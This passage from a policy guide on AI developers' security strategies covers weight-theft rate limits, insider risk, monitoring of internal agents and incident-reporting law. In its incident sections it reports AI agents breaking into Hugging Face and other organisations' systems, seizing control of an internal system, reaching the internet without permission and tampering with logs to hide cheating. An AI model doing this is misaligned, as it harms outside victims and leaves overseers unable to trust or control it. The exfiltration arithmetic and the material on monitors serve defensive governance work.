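| Full copy, one path | 2 TB | 1 MB a second | 23 days |
| Compressed by 30%, one path | 1.4 TB | 1 MB a second | 16 days |
| Four bits per weight, one path | 0.5 TB | 1 MB a second | 5.8 days |
| Full copy, ten paths | 2 TB | 10 MB a second | 2.3 days |
| Four bits per weight, ten paths | 0.5 TB | 10 MB a second | 14 hours |
| Full copy, higher limit | 2 TB | 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours |
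| Four bits per weight, ten paths, higher limit | 0.5 TB | 1,000 MB a second | 8 minutes |

A rate limit can give a developer three weeks to respond to an alert or almost no time, depending on how it is set. A strategy that mentions such a limit should state the rate, at least to a regulator, and whether it applies to each machine or to all machines combined.

A developer can base the rate limit on how quickly it detects theft. Suppose its monitoring reliably finds an unexplained transfer within five days, and it wants a theft to take at least twice as long. Copying out the smallest useful copy, 0.5 terabytes, must then take at least ten days, or 864,000 seconds. The limit for all paths combined is therefore 5 × 10^11 bytes ÷ 864,000 seconds, or about 0.58 megabytes a second.

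This limit is less restrictive than it sounds for servers that only answer questions. A token of English text is about four bytes, so 0.58 megabytes a second could carry roughly 145,000 tokens a second. Images and video need far more bandwidth. The limit is most disruptive in training and research, where engineers move datasets and checkpoints all day. They will ask for exceptions, and each exception gives a thief another way to take data out.

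It also matters where the developer enforces the limit. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces its limit at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. An intruder who takes over the network's control software might raise a limit that exists only in that software, but could not change one built into a device without physical access to it.

Rate limits do not stop a person from walking out with a disk, and algorithmic insights take up too little space for rate limits to delay their theft.

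Instead of a weak statement such as "We monitor and restrict outbound traffic", Larkfield could write: "Since October 2026, all outgoing traffic from our research cluster has shared a limit of 0.5 megabytes a second, set in equipment that research staff cannot change. The network security manager is responsible for the limit. Transfers to our backup provider, about 3 terabytes a week, bypass it." The exception is embarrassing to disclose, because 3 terabytes is more than a full copy of a trillion-parameter model, but a regulator who didn't know about it would think the research cluster much safer than it is.

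### Buildings and suppliers

Data-centre security protects against theft by people who can physically reach the machines. The usual measures are guards, cameras, locked cages around the servers, a rule that nobody works on the machines alone, and the destruction of failed disks on site. These measures make repairs slower and more expensive. Many developers rent their computing from cloud providers, whose technicians they did not hire. The strategy should state which of these measures the provider carries out and which the developer has confirmed first-hand.

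Supply-chain security guards against hardware and software that someone tampered with before it reached the developer. A developer can accept only software that carries its maker's digital signature, scan it, and install it from an internal repository rather than directly from the internet. Researchers then have to wait for packages they could otherwise download in seconds. The Frontier Model Forum points firms to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a public standard for showing where a program came from and how it was built.

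The model itself needs a similar check. When training ends, the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it each time a server loads them. A mismatch shows that the file has changed since. The fingerprint can't reveal tampering during training, because it would record the damaged model as the correct one.

The sentence "We work only with trusted suppliers" leaves out what happens if that trust is misplaced. A stronger version would be: "Since September 2026, our training servers have installed only scanned software from our own store. The head of engineering is responsible for this. Drivers for our AI chips come directly from the manufacturer, and we cannot inspect their source code."

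### Vetting, monitoring and pressure on staff

Vetting before hiring usually covers identity, work history, references and conflicts of interest. It is best at catching impostors, such as the North Korean workers who have taken remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. It is much worse at predicting what an honest recruit will do years later, after a divorce or a threat to a relative, so developers need to repeat the checks for sensitive roles. Vetting also delays hiring, so a good candidate may take another job.

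Role-based access attaches permissions to a job instead of a person, which limits what any one employee can steal. This protection weakens when people change jobs, because an engineer who has worked in three teams may still have the permissions of all three. The Frontier Model Forum therefore tells firms to keep their access records up to date. A strategy can report when the firm last checked people's permissions against their current work and how many permissions it removed.

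The Forum also recommends logging what staff do and looking for unusual behaviour, such as a researcher who starts downloading documents from unrelated projects. Almost all alerts will be about innocent people. If Larkfield's system wrongly flags 1% of its 600 employees each week, it will produce 312 false alarms a year, while the company might have one real thief in a decade. Someone with training should therefore begin by checking each alert quietly. Staff who feel constantly under suspicion may leave or stop telling the security team about their own mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying employees about proposed measures before introducing them, and offering counselling and ethics advisers to those who do security and safety work under heavy pressure.

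Employees also need protection from outsiders who threaten or blackmail them. A firm can offer a confidential contact outside the employee's own chain of command, promise that no one will lose their job for reporting an approach, and pay for legal advice. It can lend staff clean laptops for risky travel. Two-person approval also helps, because there is less point in threatening someone who cannot hand over the weights alone. Firms could easily say more about this in public, since a promise of help is useful only if employees and their families have heard of it.

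When someone leaves, the developer should cut off their access at once, recover their devices, change any passwords they shared and check what they downloaded in their last months. It can't take back what they remember, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A researcher there can start at a rival the next day, though trade secret law still forbids them to take documents or use their old employer's secrets. British employers can put a departing employee on "garden leave", a paid notice period away from work, while some of what they know goes out of date. Contractors are easy to overlook because their own employer may not tell the developer that they have left.

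### The limits of employment and privacy law

A developer that promises in its strategy to vet and monitor everyone may be promising something illegal. American employers need a candidate's written permission before they buy a background report, and must show the candidate the report before rejecting them because of it. Federal law also bars most private companies from using lie detectors in hiring. New York requires employers that monitor email or internet use to tell new staff in writing.

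European law is stricter. Monitoring has to be necessary and proportionate, and an employer can rarely rely on employees' consent, because people who fear for their jobs are not free to refuse. Companies can process criminal records only where the law specifically allows it. The AI Act also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, so a tool that searched video calls for signs of guilt would probably be illegal. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say when employers introduce monitoring technology. British data protection rules are similar to the EU's.

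The strategy should describe how the firm keeps whistleblowers' reports out of its insider-threat work. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and a monitoring system that flagged every message to a regulator could expose these staff.

"All employees undergo rigorous vetting and continuous monitoring" is a weak sentence, and a company with a European office may be admitting to unlawful monitoring by writing it. Larkfield could instead write: "We have checked the identity, work history and references of all 45 employees who can copy our strongest model's weights, and we repeat the checks every two years. The head of personnel security is responsible. We have seen only our cloud provider's own summary of its checks on its administrators. We do not use automated alerts on staff in our Munich office, where we are still in talks with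 the works council."

### Internal AI agents

AI agents are insiders too, but they work faster than employees and in greater numbers. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage. This applies even when nobody is attacking, because a model that behaved well in testing may behave differently on a slightly different task. Developers also need safeguards before a model is ready for sale. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

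Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a particular job and to the employee who started it. If it uses the employee's login instead, the logs will attribute its actions to the employee, and it will have all of the employee's permissions. An agent fixing one program needs access to that program's files, but not to the payroll system or the weights. With permissions this narrow, however, the agent keeps stopping to request more, and people who see fifty requests a day start approving them without looking. The leaders consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission rules for agents third in importance. The paper discloses that one author has a conflict of interest, having co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

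Network isolation keeps an agent away from the internet and from internal systems it doesn't need. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had designed its new controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. It said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environment. The same rules have to cover outside testers who run the developer's models. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic now sets stricter requirements for third parties and monitors the tests in real time.

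Logs should record each action an agent takes and be stored where the agent cannot edit them. Nobody can read them all, so developers use other AI systems to review them. In the system OpenAI described in August, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that models may collude when a company uses AI to assess its other models, so a strategy should state whether the monitor is a copy of the model it watches.

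### OpenAI's account of containment and its halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, shows how one developer describes these safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes it in detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

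During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not believe that training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. A sandbox restricts what the model can access, a virtual machine isolates the job from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before another model does. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

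Staff then begin to use the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a large change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of past work in Codex, its coding assistant. Afterwards, the company monitors all the model's activity, looking especially for attempts to send data out.

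OpenAI has built a central switch to stop jobs in its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that the switch acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because servers briefly store their permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This is a good description of a safeguard because it states what the safeguard covers, how quickly it works and what happens when it fails.

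However, the number covers only the last step, because it is measured from when someone decides to intervene. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes later and that an employee acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had used it. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

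Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agents are doing. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and in 35 seconds that many agents do a combined 97 hours or so of work. At a combined 1 megabyte a second, they could send out 35 megabytes, which is a tiny fraction of a large model's weights but more than enough for a password or a description of a training method.

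Control Room covers only research infrastructure, so the 35-second promise does not apply to the models that customers use or that employees use for daily work. Stopping a model's output also may not stop a program that the model has already started on another machine. Stan also reports doubts from experts, who say that large models run across many data centres, some of which the company may not control.

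Some of the wording leaves room for exceptions that 日本時事新聞 does not explain. OpenAI monitors "most" uses of its frontier models inside and outside the company. Employees who use Codex must "as a rule" let an automatic reviewer check risky actions. An internal safety group "may" examine decisions at each stage. The news report gives no figures for how often the monitoring misses something or raises a false alarm, how many people can order a halt, or how often they practise doing so. It describes the dangers from models and their users at length, but does not mention how many employees can copy the weights or which class of thief OpenAI could stop. Some of this is better kept from the public, but OpenAI could give the figures to a regulator.

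A weak description of Larkfield's agents would be: "Our agents operate in secure, monitored environments with human oversight." A strong one would be: "Since 15 November 2026, every agent on our research cluster has had its own identity, no internet access and a log that it cannot edit. Any of six duty engineers can halt all of these agents within one minute of deciding to, and must do so if they cannot explain an alert within 15 minutes. The head of research infrastructure is responsible for these safeguards and tests the off switch every month. The safeguards do not yet cover the coding agents on 180 employees' laptops, which can reach the internet. We will move those agents to the cluster by March 2027." A regulator will probably ask why Larkfield is leaving the laptop agents running until the move, and the company should have an answer ready.

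## Detecting, handling and reporting security incidents

Some safeguards will fail, so a security strategy has to explain how the developer would detect a failure and respond. People handling a break-in have little time to debate whether it is serious or who has the authority to stop an expensive training run. The developer should establish beforehand what counts as an incident, who is in charge, how fast it can cut off access, what evidence to keep, and whom to tell by when.

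### How OpenAI traced an intrusion to its own agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability they were taking. Hugging Face detected the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery only to "earlier this week". By the time it was published, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

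On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents in one of its tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did.

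OpenAI therefore published within about a day of making the connection. But it had missed several warnings before the intrusion, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported in August. The technical report that OpenAI published that month gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
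| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing an internal system during a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After that system crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
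| 19 July | A new alert fired, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but the on-call staff who read it let the test continue. Their mistake was harder to see at the time because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, but these agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems instead of the test's targets. If a written rule had said that any such attack stops the test, the staff would not have had to judge how serious it was.

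### What counts as an incident, and who decides

OpenAI has since begun writing rules of this kind. Its new protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify the organisations affected and approve a restart. The power to approve a restart is easy to overlook. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system, before the people responsible for incident response understood how much the agents had been communicating.

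Incidents should be defined by what happened rather than by their cause, because the cause may take weeks to establish. Anthropic described intrusions by its own agents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it makes no difference to a company whose database an agent has entered.

The definition should also cover unauthorized use of a model, even when its weights are not stolen. A group reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview in this way.

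Larkfield could write: "We treat it as an incident when any person or agent uses, copies or alters our models, code or training methods without permission, or enters another organisation's systems. An alert counts as an incident until someone explains it. Any duty engineer can stop the work involved. Only the head of security can approve a restart, and must first record why it is safe."

### Cutting off access without losing the evidence

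The alert on 19 July fired at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, while the alert was still under investigation, agents used stolen credentials to read OpenAI's stored secrets. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Stopping them within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented the agents from reading the secrets. The strategy's target time for cutting off access should therefore be measured from the first alert.

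Stopping the tests did not shut down every copy of the model. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Developers need the inventory of models and copies as much in an emergency as in planning.

Fast containment can destroy evidence, since rebuilding a compromised machine erases the traces on it. Responders should copy the disks and logs first if they can do so without leaving the intruder connected. OpenAI could identify its victim partly because it had kept the files that the agents left on the other company's service. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with AI in hours instead of days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use an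 open-weight model on its own machines. A developer should test its investigation tools on realistic attack data before an incident.

The strategy should also state how long the firm keeps its logs. In July, Anthropic found an intrusion that dated back to April. It could not have found the intrusion in its transcripts if it had deleted them after a month.

### Victims who have not noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The exercises should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, left a connection open.

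In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

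Anthropic began reviewing its records on Thursday 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic acted quickly once the review began, but the Office of Representative Casar published a letter complaining that it had failed to detect the attacks for months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks either. A promise to report incidents "promptly after discovery" means little if the developer rarely looks for them, so a strategy should also specify how often someone reviews old records.

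OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government. One of its agents, which was researching medical spending, broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident and 83 days after the breach. It used an address the agency keeps for tips from the public.

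Staff there saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

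OpenAI had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records, and Albanese later called the direct effects minor. But the flaw that let the agent in was still there when Services Australia checked on 15 September, so anyone else who found it could have used it all summer. OpenAI could have warned the agency about the flaw in August and sent the rest of its findings later.

The government was also slow. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called OpenAI's timing and method "inadequate" but also found that the government's own procedures were not designed for such an incident. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI incident reports by fixed deadlines. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information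 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by keeping a list of government cyber agencies' emergency numbers and calling until someone confirms receipt of the report.

### The legal deadlines

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The first report need only include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law.

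New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The amended Act follows California's definition of an incident.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office an initial report within a period that depends on the harm:

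- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights by people or by the model itself.
- **Ten days:** a death.
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the Code covered the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it, because it made the connection on 20 July.

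Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can delay the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. European and British data protection laws require companies to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

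If a developer's agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the AI laws do not require the developer to warn that organisation. OpenAI could have met every deadline in California without telling Australia anything. A strategy therefore needs its own deadline for telling victims.

### Whether California requires a report of a quiet theft

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, but only if the result is "death or bodily injury". Copying the weights therefore does not qualify under it if nobody has yet come to harm. The third kind, loss of control of a model, has the same condition.

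The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property includes intangible property, so the theft of a leading model's weights might meet the dollar threshold. But the loss must also come from an incident in which the model itself gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A person copying the weights would not meet this condition.

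The fourth kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, but it doesn't cover theft by a person. No part of the definition therefore requires a developer to report such a theft if it injures no one. If the thief later used the model to hurt someone, the developer would have to report that, but only after discovering the connection.

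The result is different if the model copies itself out of the developer's systems. Hiding the copy from the developer could meet the fourth definition, and evading the developer's control might meet the second if the loss exceeded $1 billion. The developer could dispute the loss because it would still have the original model.

The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. Some of the models tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating, which looks like deception, but the fourth definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Even then, a regulator would have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

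A high reporting threshold spares officials reports of every suspicious login. It makes less sense for the theft of a complete frontier model, which should be rare and can't be reversed by the developer. California could require developers to report any confirmed exfiltration of a complete frontier model's weights without receiving many more reports. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, which covered theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced it.

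### One theft under each regime

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 12 January 2027, Larkfield receives an alert about a large download from its backup provider. At 9 a.m. on Thursday it confirms that someone used a stolen administrator login to copy a late checkpoint of Larkfield 4. Nobody has been harmed. The model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and Larkfield has signed the EU Code.

In a second version of the story, one of Larkfield's own agents makes the copy during ordinary research and falsifies the logs to hide it. The table is based on the assumption that this materially increases catastrophic risk. All deadlines run from Thursday's confirmation unless the table gives another starting point.

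| Regime | A person stole the copy | An agent made the copy and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | 29 January; 9 a.m. on 15 January if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | 9 a.m. on 17 January |
| EU Code of Practice | 19 January | 19 January |
| EU and UK data protection law | 9 a.m. on 17 January, if the copy contains personal data and the theft puts people at risk | The same |
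| US securities rules | None, because Larkfield is unlisted; 22 January if it were listed and judged the theft material on 15 January | The same |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None |

If a person stole the weights, Larkfield would have to tell the EU within five days but might never have to tell California, New York or the US federal government. Even the EU deadline might not apply, because Larkfield has not released the model and the AI Act exempts some research. Without the Code, the case for requiring a report would be weaker still, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and property damage but not stolen weights.

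The data protection deadline is also uncertain, because the weights alone might contain personal data. European regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Larkfield's lawyers should settle that question before a theft, because 72 hours is too short to resolve it from scratch. They should also treat Tuesday's alert as the possible start of every period, which would bring most of the deadlines forward by two days.

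### How soon to speak

Hugging Face's first notice did not identify the attacker or say whether customers had lost data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens at once. Dubach judges in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this was the right level of certainty for a first notice. The company published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

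Early accounts of an incident are often wrong or incomplete. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called one of the models involved "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed then that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. These corrections were awkward for OpenAI, but if it had waited for them before going public, other companies would have learned of the incident a week later. Anthropic started its own review because of OpenAI's announcement and found its three incidents within three days of it.

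Lawyers have reason to be cautious about early statements on an incident, since a plaintiff can quote an admission and a mistaken reassurance can look like deception. SB 53 reduces the risk from mistaken reassurances by protecting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can reduce it further by marking what it has confirmed, what it suspects and what it has not checked. Staying silent also has legal risks, especially if documents later show how long the company knew about the incident.

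Publicly describing an unrepaired flaw could invite more break-ins, and announcing a theft could prompt the thief to hide the stolen weights before the police find them. These risks are a better reason to delay some details than to delay all notice, because the company can avoid them by telephoning the victim and the police and sending regulators a confidential report.

Larkfield could therefore promise more than the law requires: "If we confirm that our agents or stolen credentials have harmed an organisation, we will telephone it within 24 hours, or sooner if it needs to close a flaw. We will report any theft of weights to the FBI, California and the EU AI Office within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. We will tell the public within seven days, unless the police ask us in writing to wait. The head of security is responsible for meeting these deadlines, and the chief executive cannot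 extend them alone."

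## How a security strategy differs from a voluntary safety framework

Several leading developers made public promises about security before any law required them to, most of them in their safety frameworks. These frameworks mostly cover what a company will do if a future model becomes dangerous. They contain little about who could steal the models the company has now, so a company may be wrong to think its framework is already a security strategy.

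### From promises about weights to published frameworks

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights, and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best available at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies did not say which kinds of attacker they would defend against or set a deadline, and the White House did not appoint anyone to check that they kept the commitments.

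In the same year the research organisation METR proposed a different kind of promise, in which a developer says in advance which capabilities would make it strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

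METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. Two of them, capability thresholds and security for model weights, make up the basic mechanism. Two more are conditions for halting a model's release and for halting its development. The others concern safeguards on released models, how thoroughly and how often the company tests, who holds it to account, and how it updates the policy. Every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver includes weight security, but only nine of those eleven also set capability thresholds. Cohere and NVIDIA promise to protect weights without tying the protection to what a model can do. Eight companies state conditions for halting development. These counts don't measure how detailed a policy is, so a single vague sentence about security could count as much as ten pages.

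### How a threshold triggers a security standard

Under a voluntary safety framework, a company first describes how its models could contribute to a severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It then defines the capability threshold at which this harm becomes realistic and tests whether its models cross it. If one does, the company must meet the security standard it promised for that threshold. If it cannot, it should stop releasing or developing the model.

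The reasoning is that protection should grow with the damage a thief could do. A company then avoids paying for defences against intelligence services while its models are still fairly harmless. The method depends on tests that can miss a capability, so some companies add a safety margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

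OpenAI has gone through these steps with its Astra models. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. At Critical, the company requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. OpenAI had not yet specified security controls for that level, and said it would halt development until it had done so.

In August 2026 OpenAI thought Astra might be close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber-related work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also began rewriting its safety framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold. Astra could find and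 exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

This is fairly good evidence that thresholds can affect what a company does, although the Hugging Face intrusion had already given OpenAI a strong reason to tighten security. It also shows a weakness in the method, because OpenAI was still working out its rules for Critical models while it was training one.

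The invented developer Larkfield would face a similar problem, because it needs until December 2028 to reach SL4. Suppose it had promised SL4 for any model that could do the work of a research team, and found through testing in March 2027 that it had such a model. Larkfield would then have to halt work for 21 months or keep a model it could not protect as promised. To avoid this, it would have to start building the protection once it expected a future model to cross the threshold, long before a test showed that one had.

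### Six differences from a security strategy

A safety framework adds protection only when a model reaches a capability threshold, whereas a security strategy applies as soon as the company has something worth stealing. Larkfield's released model, Larkfield 3, might be far below every threshold for weapons or cyberattacks and still be worth $1 billion to a competitor. Larkfield's framework could then promise no extra security for the model that earns most of the company's revenue.

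The two documents also differ in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, and the company says it did not design the policy to be comprehensive. A security strategy has to cover losses that are not catastrophic, such as the theft of a training method, and assets that no capability test measures, such as backups and logs. Much of a framework does not belong in a security strategy, including tests of whether a model can help make a weapon or whether users can get around its refusals, because these tests are about what the model does in use.

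Voluntary safety frameworks mostly describe what a company will do in the future. A company with no controls today could truthfully write, "If our models reach this level, we will apply stronger controls." Security strategies also contain promises, but each promise should start from a description of the company's current security. Larkfield's strategy lists SL2 as the current level for its main weights and sets September 2027 as the date for SL3, so a reader can see the gap and how long it is planned to last.

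A security strategy is also more detailed than a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, monitoring, logins that require more than a password, and approval by several people among the protections for unreleased weights. It omits how many people can copy the weights, which systems are exempt from the approval rule, and who is responsible for that rule. This level of detail may be enough for a public document about many kinds of risk, but an official could not judge OpenAI's security from it.

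Companies write frameworks for the public, whereas a security strategy usually needs a confidential version for regulators. Anthropic restricts some details even among its own employees. It used to share unredacted copies of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with all staff who had regular clearance, but it said that as it grew, some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely. Since July 2026 it has promised to share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees, and it gives the rest a version with a few redactions.

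The last difference is what happens when a company breaks or changes a promise. With a purely voluntary framework, the main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment, unless the promise misled customers or investors. The company can also rewrite a promise it would otherwise break. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and keeps a log of the changes, which makes a weakened promise easier to notice but doesn't prevent the company from weakening it.

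A company has less room to rewrite statements of fact. If Larkfield writes in its strategy that two people approve every copy of its weights, and they do not, the statement was false when Larkfield made it, and changing the next edition will not alter that.

### What five developers promise

The table below compares the security passages of five developers' frameworks. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 texts, which the companies may have revised since. Anthropic's current policy keeps the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), so its entry uses the limits Anthropic set for that standard in 2025.

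| Text | Attackers the company aims to stop | What triggers the protection | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Most attackers, under ASL-3 | A model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten elite non-state groups, and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights |
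| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | None named | High or Critical capability | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | None named | None; covers models subject to the California and EU rules | None stated, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures |
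| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Those matching about SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | A "critical capability level"; about SL4 applies when AI could fully automate AI research | The levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind's adoption may depend on other companies |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, 2025 | None named | High or critical risk that the model would enable a catastrophic attack | At critical risk, Meta promises only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
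| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | Motivated attackers without state backing | None; xAI describes the protection as already in place | States |

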